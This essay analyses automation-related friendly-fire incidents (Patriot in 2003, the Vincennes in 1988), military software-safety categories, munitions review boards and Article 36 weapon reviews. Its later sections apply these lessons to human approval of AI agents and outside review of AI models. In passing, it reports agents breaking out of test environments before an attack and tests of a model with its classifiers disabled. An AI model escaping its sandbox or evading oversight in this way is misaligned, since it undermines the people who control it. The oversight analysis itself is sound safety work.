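The Patriot system has two operating modes, as *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains. Its author, John Hawley, was an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defense systems. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system intended for nuclear war, and the Army at first told units not to use it. That changed after crews used it in the 1991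 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step.

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq was descending toward a base in Kuwait. The crew of a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles saw the Tornado displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard.

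A British board of inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that many things had contributed, few of them equipment failures:

| Part of the system | What happened | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF equipment | It probably lost power, without a cockpit warning | Yes |
| Patriot's classification software | It matched the Tornado's descent to its criteria for an anti-radiation missile | No |
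| The battery's IFF equipment | It could send encrypted queries, but lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used | No, but nobody had loaded the codes |
| The link to battalion headquarters | It ran through a neighboring battery, because the crew's own communications equipment was still in transit | No, but the crew knew less about the airspace |
| The Tornado's route home | Planners had not taken the Patriot positions into account | No, the pilot followed the published procedure |
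| The Patriot crew | They followed their training and the rules for self-defense | No |

The classification criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also criticized the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

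US investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that an encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack. But repairing IFF equipment alone would leave the next aircraft with a failed transponder in the same danger. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, which seems the better reading.

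It is less clear whether the crew gave the order to fire or failed to stop the system from firing. The British summary describes the crew deciding to launch, while Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode.

### When "ready" meant "fire"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

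On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. Hawley says the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the fight at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the launchers prepared, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the ballistic missile, the interceptor found one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

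The standby setting was a reasonable idea, but it was the system's only safeguard against an unintended launch. In automatic mode, the system would launch a missile as soon as anyone took the launchers off standby, even if they did so for another reason. A fuze engineer would object to combining arming and firing in one step.

A second battery's report also made the error look confirmed. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes an official summary in which a battery reported a missile, the command center agreed, and a second battery then detected it. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report was weak evidence, for the same reason that a second lock in a cracked fuze housing adds little protection.

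The accounts of the order differ. The Post reports that the command center ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as saying the center ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. Hawley wrote 14 years later, but his account explains how a missile could leave the launcher before the officer in charge meant to fire.

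An Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so this made Patriot nearly useless for the rest of the war, but no more missiles came.

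### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, so almost everything in the sky was friendly.

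Such a lopsided ratio makes even rare errors important. Suppose the software mistook 1 in every 10,000 friendly flights for a missile. It would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. In practice, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is only about 1 in 20,000 coalition flights, but an operator looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, which was roughly one time in five or six. Training crews to trust the software made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but much less sense in Iraq.

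The encrypted IFF mode had also performed poorly in many exercises, so the board was puzzled that it had still not been fixed. The board found that Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". It recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley agrees that crews trusted the system too much, but he doubts that people can supervise it well. The general who asked him to investigate described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who rarely intervene also lose the skill they need to do so. Hawley had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". He has an obvious interest in that verdict, but the two official inquiries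 support his view that crews trusted the system too much.

He does not oppose automation, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. He reported that by 2017 the Army had taught crews to question the system's classifications and had added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. But the training was still too short, and similar errors occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

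### A climbing airliner reported as descending

The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the most advanced radar and missile system at sea. On 3 July 1988 she was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The flight was 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident, describes several errors over the next few minutes:

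- Aegis detected a military IFF signal, probably from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator attributed it to the airliner.
- A sailor checked the flight schedule and didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late.
- Aegis at first labeled the airliner track 4474. The computer then matched it with a track from another ship, gave it the number 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about 4474, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet.

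Aegis's own data showed the airliner climbing and sending only a civilian code. Rogers fired two missiles, and both hit.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had worked out that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing and gave off none of the electronic signals of an F-14. He did not pass on his view because he assumed that the Vincennes, with her better radar, had a clearer picture, so he was relying on another ship's automation. Radar on a third ship, the Montgomery, also showed the airliner level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

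After the attack, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the aircraft had been descending at 520 miles an hour, but Aegis reportedly showed it climbing at about 400, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The reading for the Navy jet, 450 knots, is about 518 miles an hour, so Crowe's figure may well have come from that reading.

### The Fogarty inquiry and its critics

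Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that Rogers had "acted in a prudent manner", given the information he used, the short time he had and his belief that his ship was in danger. Fogarty attributed the misreadings to the stress of combat. The Navy published his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), with Crowe's review.

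Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and had collected accurate data. He added that nobody had ever claimed it could identify a type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment. But he also gave reasons to question the design. The equipment that sent IFF queries did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, so unless an operator adjusted it by hand, it might receive a signal from something else. Crowe also suggested that the main display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and asked for more work to help crews make rapid decisions with Aegis.

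In Crowe's view, the crew's mistakes probably made little difference. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This is a fair defense of Rogers, but the procedure was still flawed because it counted an aircraft that failed to identify itself as an enemy, whereas a fuze that senses nothing stays unarmed. The Navy had a serious reason for the procedure, since an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before, but an airliner could easily stay silent by accident. The Vincennes sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on an international one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was talking to controllers for much of the flight.

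Critics also objected because the first public version of the report omitted that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, against standing orders, after her helicopter reported gunfire. Crowe had said the ship was in international waters and later admitted this was wrong. He listed the gunboat fight among the problems Rogers could not control, but according to Cox, some other commanders thought Rogers had brought it on himself.

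The emphasis on stress is open to question too. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, proposed looking at organizational factors and the wider context. Crowe conceded that investigators had been unable to reconcile the reports of a descent with the ship's data. The reused track number explains at least one of those reports better than stress does, because it would have misled a calm captain as well. But one operator reported a descent several times and three others supported him, so stress may still have played a part.

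### How MIL-STD-882E would analyze the choice of target

Functional hazard analysis and systems-of-systems hazard analysis suit these cases. The Department of Defense added both tasks in 882E, and they appear in the list of changes that DeLuca and Vega reproduce.

In functional hazard analysis, engineers list what a system has to do and ask what would happen if each function failed, was performed incorrectly or happened at the wrong time. The result depends heavily on how they word the function. Patriot worked correctly on the Tornado if its function was to compare a radar track with stored criteria, but it failed if its function was to distinguish enemy missiles from friendly aircraft. The second wording is more useful because it leads engineers to ask what happens to a friendly aircraft that resembles a missile.

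Systems-of-systems analysis looks for hazards that arise when separately developed systems work together. For Patriot, analysts would ask, for example, what the battery does when a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descends toward it. A good analysis might have found that hazard before the war. But the British owned the Tornado, the US Army owned the Patriot, and a coalition headquarters coordinated the airspace, so no program manager working under 882E could have changed all three.

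For software, engineers start with 882E's five categories of control. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, outlines the procedure. Engineers combine the control category with the severity of the possible mishap to get a criticality index, which determines the "level of rigor", the minimum analysis and testing the software must undergo. For a Catastrophic mishap, the requirements are:

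| Control category | What the software does | Minimum level of rigor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way to detect and stop an error in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information an operator must act on at once to prevent a mishap | Same as category 1 |
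| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups | Same, but without code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing hazardous and provides no safety information | No safety-specific work |

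Patriot is older than these rules but is a good test of them. In automatic mode, the firing software belongs in category 2 if operators have time to stop it, and in category 1 if a ballistic missile is arriving too fast for that. The required work is the same either way. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to complete the command, which suggests category 3. That category also requires independent backups, such as a working IFF system and a good link to headquarters.

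The battery that shot down the Tornado had little of either, so its software would have fitted category 2 better even in semi-automatic mode. Engineers assign the category during design, but the right category can depend on whether a battery has received its radios.

### Operators who only confirm

These categories account for whether a person can intervene, but not whether that person has a reason to. A Patriot operator who sees a missile symbol is looking at the software's conclusion. Suppose the software mislabels ten friendly aircraft during a campaign. If operators have separate information and catch nine of the errors, they lose one aircraft. If they have only the symbol and approve 95 percent of the software's proposals, they will probably lose nine or ten, about as many as in automatic mode. The software would still fall into a less demanding category because a person had to approve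 each shot.

Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He writes that American rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had defined it clearly, and developers would claim to meet the requirement by having someone sit at the console. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and developers could make a similar claim about that policy if nobody tests how operators make those judgments.

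The Vincennes is an even harder case for the categories. On a literal reading, the Aegis display belongs in category 4, because Rogers did not have to act to avoid the mishap, only to hold his fire. The display would therefore have needed less analysis than Patriot's software, which had more control over its weapon, yet the display contributed to 290 deaths and Patriot's software to three.

A program could deal with this by measuring how often operators overrule the software when it is wrong. During exercises, trainers could insert false tracks without warning and count how many the crews shoot at. If crews shoot at nearly all of them, engineers should treat the software as autonomous, regardless of the operating manual. These tests would add expense, and crews who expected false tracks might become too slow against real missiles, so trainers would also have to count those errors.

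### Whether friendly fire is a safety failure

The deaths were unintentional and so fit 882E's definition of a mishap, though some would call these incidents command problems rather than safety failures. Several of the causes also lay in equipment design.

Armed forces nonetheless investigate friendly fire under separate rules. Under DoDI 6055.07, the Pentagon's instruction on mishap investigations, the regional commander generally convenes a legal investigation, and any safety investigation is conducted separately. This makes sense because families and allies want to know whether anyone is to blame, and witnesses talk more freely to a safety investigator if their answers cannot be used to punish them. In the Tornado case, the British board recommended sending its full report to two American bodies, a Board of Officers and a Safety Board.

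People may mistake the legal answer for the whole answer. A finding of no negligence means the crew did what the Army expected of them, which should worry an engineer because the next crew will do the same. The legal and engineering questions can also overlap. In the same document, Crowe recommended withdrawing the one letter of censure issued over the Vincennes and asked for changes to the display.

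More recently, the Navy has published findings on friendly fire alongside findings on ordinary accidents. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group. A year later the Navy released investigations of this and three other incidents in the same deployment, including the loss of a jet that went overboard with its tow tractor. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) refers to all four as mishaps and reports that officials called each one preventable.

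### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory of accidents that fits these cases well. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues that accidents result from inadequate control over how a system behaves, including how its parts interact, and can happen even when every part works. A controller, either a person or a computer, acts on a picture of the situation. If that picture is wrong and nothing corrects it, an action can kill people even when it is carried out perfectly.

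One of her main examples is the 1994 shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq, which killed 26 people. The helicopters carried people and supplies to Kurdish villages. The GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* describes a sensible division of work in which radar aircraft were supposed to identify everything in the area and fighters were to enter first and make sure it was clear. But the helicopters were already inside when the fighters arrived, so the rule that fighters enter first, which was meant to protect the helicopters, made them look like intruders.

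There are good objections to Leveson's theory. A part did fail in the Tornado case, and a conventional fault tree could have included a missing IFF reply. The theory is also difficult to disprove, because it is easy to say after any accident that control was inadequate, and it doesn't provide the probabilities that 882E's risk matrix needs. Hawley's 1992 paper is a partial answer, because it identified the likely errors 11 years before they happened. He admits that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many. Such predictions are enough to improve a design, but they don't provide the figure needed by an official who has to accept a numerical risk.

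Hawley borrows a more pessimistic idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called some failures of complex systems "normal accidents" because unexpected interactions make them inevitable. If Perrow is right, better training and displays will make such errors rarer but won't eliminate them, and commanders also have to decide where to use automatic fire.

### AI agents and the wrong target

Arming controls don't help once an AI agent has chosen the wrong object. An agent might have valid credentials, a working sandbox and a person's approval to shut down a server, and still shut down one that belongs to a clinic. The approval adds little protection if the approver sees only the agent's description of the target. A better system would give the approver a separate record of who owns the server and refuse to act on any target whose owner it can't establish, which is the opposite of "assumed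 hostile".

Approval can become a formality, so developers should also check whether approvers ever refuse. They could occasionally submit a harmless but wrong request and record how many people approve it.

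## Independent weapon safety review boards

The US armed services send each new munition to a standing board of specialists, which reviews the design before the service puts the weapon into use. The specialists come from outside the program that developed the munition because people who work for the program would find it hard to refuse approval, and an approver who never refuses adds little protection.

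### The boards and their panels

In May 1965 munitions exploded among parked aircraft at Bien Hoa air base in South Vietnam, and that September the Air Force set up a safety group that later became its review board, according to the Department of the Air Force (2025). The Navy created its board in 1967, after the fires on the Oriskany and the Forrestal. Barth (2026), in *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes*, reports that the Army formally established its fuze board in 1970.

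| Service | Who reviews the whole weapon | Who reviews the fuze |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and Marine Corps | Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board | A technical panel that reports to the board |
| Army | Army Weapon System Safety Review Board | Army Fuze Safety Review Board |
| Air Force and Space Force | Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board | The same board |

The Navy has a second technical panel, for safety-critical software. Soto, a member of the fuze panel, said at a 2011 industry conference that the Navy began using such panels in the late 1980s, partly because specialists could examine a design in more depth and save the full board time.

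If two or more services will use a weapon, a Pentagon instruction, DoDI 5000.69, requires their boards to review it together and issue one set of findings. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), gives the details.

### One missile's way through review

Suppose the Navy is developing an air-launched missile that the Air Force will also buy. Once the fuze designers have chosen a concept, they give the Navy's board a courtesy briefing. Sauerlaender places this briefing before the first prototype, when addressing members' concerns still costs little. He also tells designers to record the reasons for any compromise between what users want and what the safety rules require, because the board will need to see them.

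The program's safety lead then collects each board's criteria, which may differ. *Fuze and ISD Qualification*, a 2007 presentation, lists some of the differences at the time. The Navy required every fuze to pass a "jolt" test, while the Air Force required a "jumble" test instead. A working group was drafting a common minimum, under which at least 30 fuzes would go through the same sequence of vibration, humidity, heat and cold.

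The Navy's fuze panel needs the program's data at least 21 days before it meets. The data include drawings and circuit diagrams, a list of every energy source in the fuze, test results, an independently checked fault tree, and a comparison of the design with each requirement in the safety standards. Redington says that every service's reviewers require "intimate knowledge of how the fuze works", with "no secret sauce". A contractor therefore can't withhold the details of a safety circuit from them as a trade secret.

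The panel usually spends four to six hours with the program and at least two more hours in private. At the end it presents draft findings, which become final only when the full board accepts them.

The program submits a safety data package at least 45 days before the review of the whole missile. The Department of Defense's *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide* describes this package as the joint boards' primary tool for evaluating a weapon. The program manager gets about two hours to present it. The boards draft their findings the same day, and their chairs sign them jointly. If one board disagrees with the others, the findings include its view.

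A munition for the Air Force alone would go to a board with 14 voting members, each from a different command or agency. The board holds three regular meetings a year. Programs must supply final drawings and fault trees 90 days before a meeting, and members normally get at least 25 days to read the resulting safety study. Any member can delay a program, regardless of the vote, by saying this was too little time, which takes the item off the agenda. The program may then wait about four months for the next regular meeting, or ask for a special one and pay the members' travel costs.

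The boards approve tests separately from service use. The Navy's board first clears a weapon for operational testing, in which its future users try it, and decides on full service afterwards. The Air Force's board generally must approve a flight test of a munition on an Air Force aircraft, unless the munition is completely inert and stays attached, or the board has already cleared it for those conditions.

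### What a board can stop

Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, a program must present every new or altered fuze design, and any new use of an existing design, to its service's board. But a negative finding does not always keep a weapon out of service.

The Navy's fuze panel can treat a design as compliant if it meets what the panel considers the intent of a requirement. If the design falls short, the program has to identify the resulting hazard, estimate the risk, consider ways to reduce it, and ask an official to accept the remaining risk. If the official accepts it, the program may not have to change the design.

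The joint process works similarly. If the boards and the program cannot agree on how to resolve a finding, each chair describes the risk and any limits on use it warrants. The program manager then takes the dispute to the officials who accept risk for the services' acquisition organizations. If those officials accept the risk, the missile can enter service over a board's objection. The program manager must document any restrictions, such as a ban on storing the missile aboard ships, and send the boards a copy.

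The Air Force's board has more leverage. No new munition may enter the inventory without certification from the service's chief of safety, who acts on the board's recommendation but may reject it. The board will not recommend certification until the program has closed every action the board assigned and published handling instructions for the weapon. The program also needs a certificate covering the danger that radio and radar emissions pose to the munition. If a certified munition later proves less safe than expected, the board can recommend withdrawing its certification.

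Findings are harder to forget when closing them takes a formal step. The Navy's fuze panel closes nothing at informal meetings, so a program has to send it a written justification or present one at a formal review. The Air Force is a little looser after a munition has passed its board's review. The board's executive secretary may list an action that cannot be completed quickly as "open inactive" until its status changes.

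### Who signs for the remaining risk

Pentagon acquisition policy matches the seniority of the official to the risk level in the 882E matrix:

| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, who oversees all its weapon programs |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs |
| Medium or Low | The program manager |

The artillery shell's storage hazard was rated a Medium risk, so the program manager could accept that risk. The program manager would also have to pay for reducing it further, which is a conflict of interest.

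A user representative at a level equivalent to the signing official must also agree to High and Serious risks. It makes sense to involve users because acquisition officials answer for cost and schedule, while the users' own people will stand next to the weapon. Users can also judge how much they would lose by waiting for a safer one. However, a command that badly wants a missile may agree too readily.

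The difference between Serious and Medium can depend on one estimate. Under the Navy panel's guidance, a program must seek risk acceptance if its missile can arm before it reaches safe separation. In calculating the remaining risk, the program can apparently claim no better than a 1 in 100 chance that the warhead goes off that early. Suppose an explosion at that point would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone in the launch crew:

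1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

This is ten times the one-in-a-million limit for Improbable, so an analyst would probably rate the event Remote and the risk Serious. The program executive officer would have to sign, and the users would have to agree. If the analyst had estimated the chance of a death at slightly below 1 in 10,000, the risk would be Medium and the program manager could accept it alone.

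It therefore matters who sets the probabilities. In November 2025 the Department of the Air Force gave its board exclusive authority to assign probabilities to hazards within a munition. Analysts working on the aircraft may take credit for precautions on the aircraft, but they may not lower the board's probabilities unless its chair agrees in writing.

### How independent the boards are

Barth calls the Army's fuze board independent, but the office that manages and chairs it is part of the Army's Armaments Center, which also has a fuze division. The Air Force board relies on an engineering office that runs its own hazard and fault tree analyses, but the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board*, a presentation for industry, also describes that office as part of the program's engineering team from the start. All 14 members Soto listed for the Navy's fuze panel came from Navy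 organizations, including six from the weapons center at China Lake, where Soto worked in the fuze and warheads division. In a joint review, the program being reviewed pays for the reviewers' travel and labor as required.

There are good reasons for these arrangements, since few people outside the services know enough about fuzes to review one, and an engineer who joins early can prevent a mistake that a later reviewer could only report. The Army board's chairman, Homesh Lalbahadur, worked on fuze malfunction investigations before joining it. The services have also made their reviews somewhat more independent. Since 2008 the Army has opened its fuze reviews to Navy and Air Force board members, who do not answer to the Army. The Air Force does not accept another service's certification in place of its own. The chair of its board comes from the service's safety center and votes only to break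 a tie, and members who lose a vote can put a minority report in the minutes.

These measures make a board fairly independent of the program manager, but not of the service that wants the weapon. If a whole service believes it urgently needs a missile, its reviewers probably believe it too.

The Air Force's November 2025 memorandum created a faster route for urgent needs. The board's chair can sign a memorandum listing a munition's known hazards, including any from unmet standards or unfinished tests. An operational official then decides whether to accept the risk to aircraft and other systems. The program must pursue full certification within 180 days or ask the chair for other arrangements. The route was due to lapse after a year unless the Air Force revised the underlying instruction sooner.

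A short review is better than none if commanders would use the weapon anyway, and the chair's signature at least puts the hazards on record. But temporary approvals can become permanent. The Navy had the same problem with insensitive-munitions waivers and responded by reviewing each one every year.

These rules describe how officials can override a board, but not how often they do. If officials regularly accepted the risks a board objected to, the board would have much less influence than its formal powers suggest.

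### Outside review of AI models

An outside reviewer of an AI model needs much the same things as a munitions board: access to the design, some power to stop a release, independence from the developer, and a way to make sure someone acts on the findings. No arrangement in place or proposed in late 2026 offers all four.

Government institutes in the UK and the US have good access to models when developers grant it. AISI could run Astra with its classifiers off, which is similar to a fuze board asking for tests with one lock missing. But this testing is voluntary, and neither institute can block a release. AISI published its results 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but no rule like the Air Force's required it to resolve them before release.

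The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and that OpenAI pledged to match this. Like the Air Force's engineering office, embedded evaluators can see problems early but may come to think like their hosts. The Air Force's rule on probabilities would help here. A company could agree not to lower the evaluators' estimate of how often a safeguard fails unless they consent in writing.

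The White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Illinois will require annual audits by law from 2028, but they are not tied to model releases, so a developer could release and replace a model between two audits.

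Incident reporting covers systems already in use. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a House subcommittee's draft for the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act. Under the draft, a Pentagon official would track AI incidents and make sure their causes are fixed. Incidents would include an AI system causing unintended harm, or operating outside its approved limits even if nobody was hurt. Including the second kind is valuable because it would catch early signs of agents breaking out of test environments, like those OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. The program would not cover that attack, however, because it applies only to the Defense Department's AI.

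The draft protects people who report in good faith, but only from penalties based on "that report alone". A contractor could still lose business if the report led to an investigation that found fault, so some contractors would probably not report. The House Armed Services Committee was due to take up the bill on 4 June 2026, and Congress can still change or drop a provision at that stage before it passes the final act.

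| Arrangement | Access to the design | Power to stop a release | Independence | Follow-up of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force munitions board | Full | Strong, but the chief of safety decides | From the program, not the service | The program must close assigned actions before certification |
| UK and US government institutes | Good, if the developer agrees | None | Strong, though they depend on developers for access | Up to the developer |
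| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the best | Only what the company grants | Weaker if the company chooses or pays them | Could be continuous |
| White House accord | Up to the company and its auditor | None in law | Depends on who picks the auditor | Through the company's own board |
| Illinois audits | Depends on what auditors may demand | Weak, because audits are not tied to releases | Depends on who picks and pays the auditor | At the latest, a year later |
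| Proposed defense incident reporting | Through reports from staff and contractors | None directly | Run by the department that uses the AI | The strongest of the AI arrangements, if enacted |

Reviewers with full access would also learn less about an AI model than about a fuze. A reviewer can find a lock that has no backup by reading a fuze's drawings, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Reviewers would have to rely more on testing the model, though they could still inspect the classifier settings, network connections and access rules around it.

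The boards' timetable also fits AI development poorly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after its predecessor, so holding a finished design for 90 days would have taken nearly the whole interval. Developers also adjust their safeguards after release, sometimes to stop an attack in progress, and a board that meets three times a year couldn't approve each change in advance. The Air Force lets its board's executive secretary approve simple items by letter and report them at the next meeting. A similar rule could cover routine changes to a classifier.

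A developer could adopt the most useful part of the Air Force's process without waiting for a law. It could refuse to release a model until it had resolved every finding from its outside testers or a named executive had signed off on each one left open.

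## Legal review of a weapon's intended effects

Safety boards look for ways a weapon could harm people by accident, while military lawyers decide whether its intended harm is lawful. A nerve gas shell, for example, would be illegal even if it had a very safe fuze.

### Article 36 and the American rules

The main international rule on these reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

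The United States never joined the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it. It has reviewed weapons under its own rules since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. In a reply to a Swedish research institute, the Department of Defense cited its acquisition directive, which requires weapons purchases to comply with domestic law, treaties and the customary law of war. A second directive covers the department's law of war program, and service regulations such as the Army's AR 27-53 specify who conducts a review.

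The ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, advises lawyers to look for specific bans first and then apply the general rules. In practice they ask:

- Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon?
- Would the weapon cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm to soldiers that serves no military purpose?
- Is it indiscriminate, either because nobody can aim it at a specific military target or because its effects cannot be limited as the law requires?

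Protocol I also prohibits weapons expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. As *New wars, new weapons?* (2002) points out, the protocol does not ban any specific weapon. The answer to the first question therefore depends largely on which other treaties a state has joined, so two allies can review the same weapon carefully and reach different results.

### How lawyers might review a new shell

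Suppose the Army develops an artillery shell whose case is partly plastic, which makes it lighter and increases its range. The program tells the lawyers what the shell is for and how units will use it, and sends test data on its accuracy and fragments. The lawyers need both because, as the ICRC explains in its guide to these reviews, they cannot assess a weapon apart from its expected method of use. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (McClelland, 2003) examines what evidence the lawyers are likely to have.

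The lawyers first find a relevant treaty, a 1980 protocol that bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The ban exists because surgeons would struggle to find such fragments. In this shell, steel fragments do most of the damage and the plastic only saves weight, so the shell passes. It would fail if its fragments were plastic instead of steel.

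Next, the lawyers compare the wounds the shell causes with its military benefit. The shell would fail if its design added suffering without helping the army, but not merely because it kills, since the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. Finally, the lawyers confirm from the accuracy data that crews can aim the shell at a military target. If the shell is much less accurate at long range, they might approve it on the condition that crews don't fire it at that range near towns.

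The approval covers only what the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* calls "normal or expected use". A state does not have to foresee every misuse, such as a commander firing the shell at a hospital. This limit is sensible, because almost any weapon can be misused and hardly any would pass otherwise. But it also means that a legal review offers little protection against a user with bad intentions.

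Few states publish their reviews, partly because the test data would help an enemy. So outsiders usually can't check whether the plastic was incidental, or whether the lawyers ever reject a weapon.

Reviews can also be fast. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, the US defense secretary set a general target of 10 days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons once the lawyers have the information they need, according to a department release that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Ten days may be enough for a device that only damages drones, because it raises few questions about wounds. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November, so the details may have changed.

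### Blinding lasers

In 1988, US Army lawyers concluded that using a laser to blind enemy soldiers would not cause unnecessary suffering. Their position had some logic, because a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy and blindness is arguably no worse than death. Opponents, including the ICRC, replied that a weapon designed to blind would leave many people with a severe, untreatable disability for life.

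The opponents largely won. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye. The Pentagon had announced a similar policy a few weeks earlier, and the United States joined the protocol in 2009.

Safety engineering could not have solved this problem, because blinding the targeted soldier was the laser's intended effect. Engineers could have protected the laser's own crew, but making the weapon more reliable would have blinded more people.

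The ban depends on what the designers intended. It does not cover a laser that blinds someone incidentally, such as one designed to measure distance or damage an enemy's optical sensors. Users must still take feasible precautions against blinding people. Two lasers that could do the same damage to an eye may therefore differ in legal status. Legal approval can also go out of date, as the 1988 opinion had by 1995, although the physics had not changed.

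### Submunitions that fail to explode

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small explosives called submunitions, some of which fail to explode. The army considers a dud a reliability failure, but it can also cause an accident if a farmer hits it with a plow ten years later.

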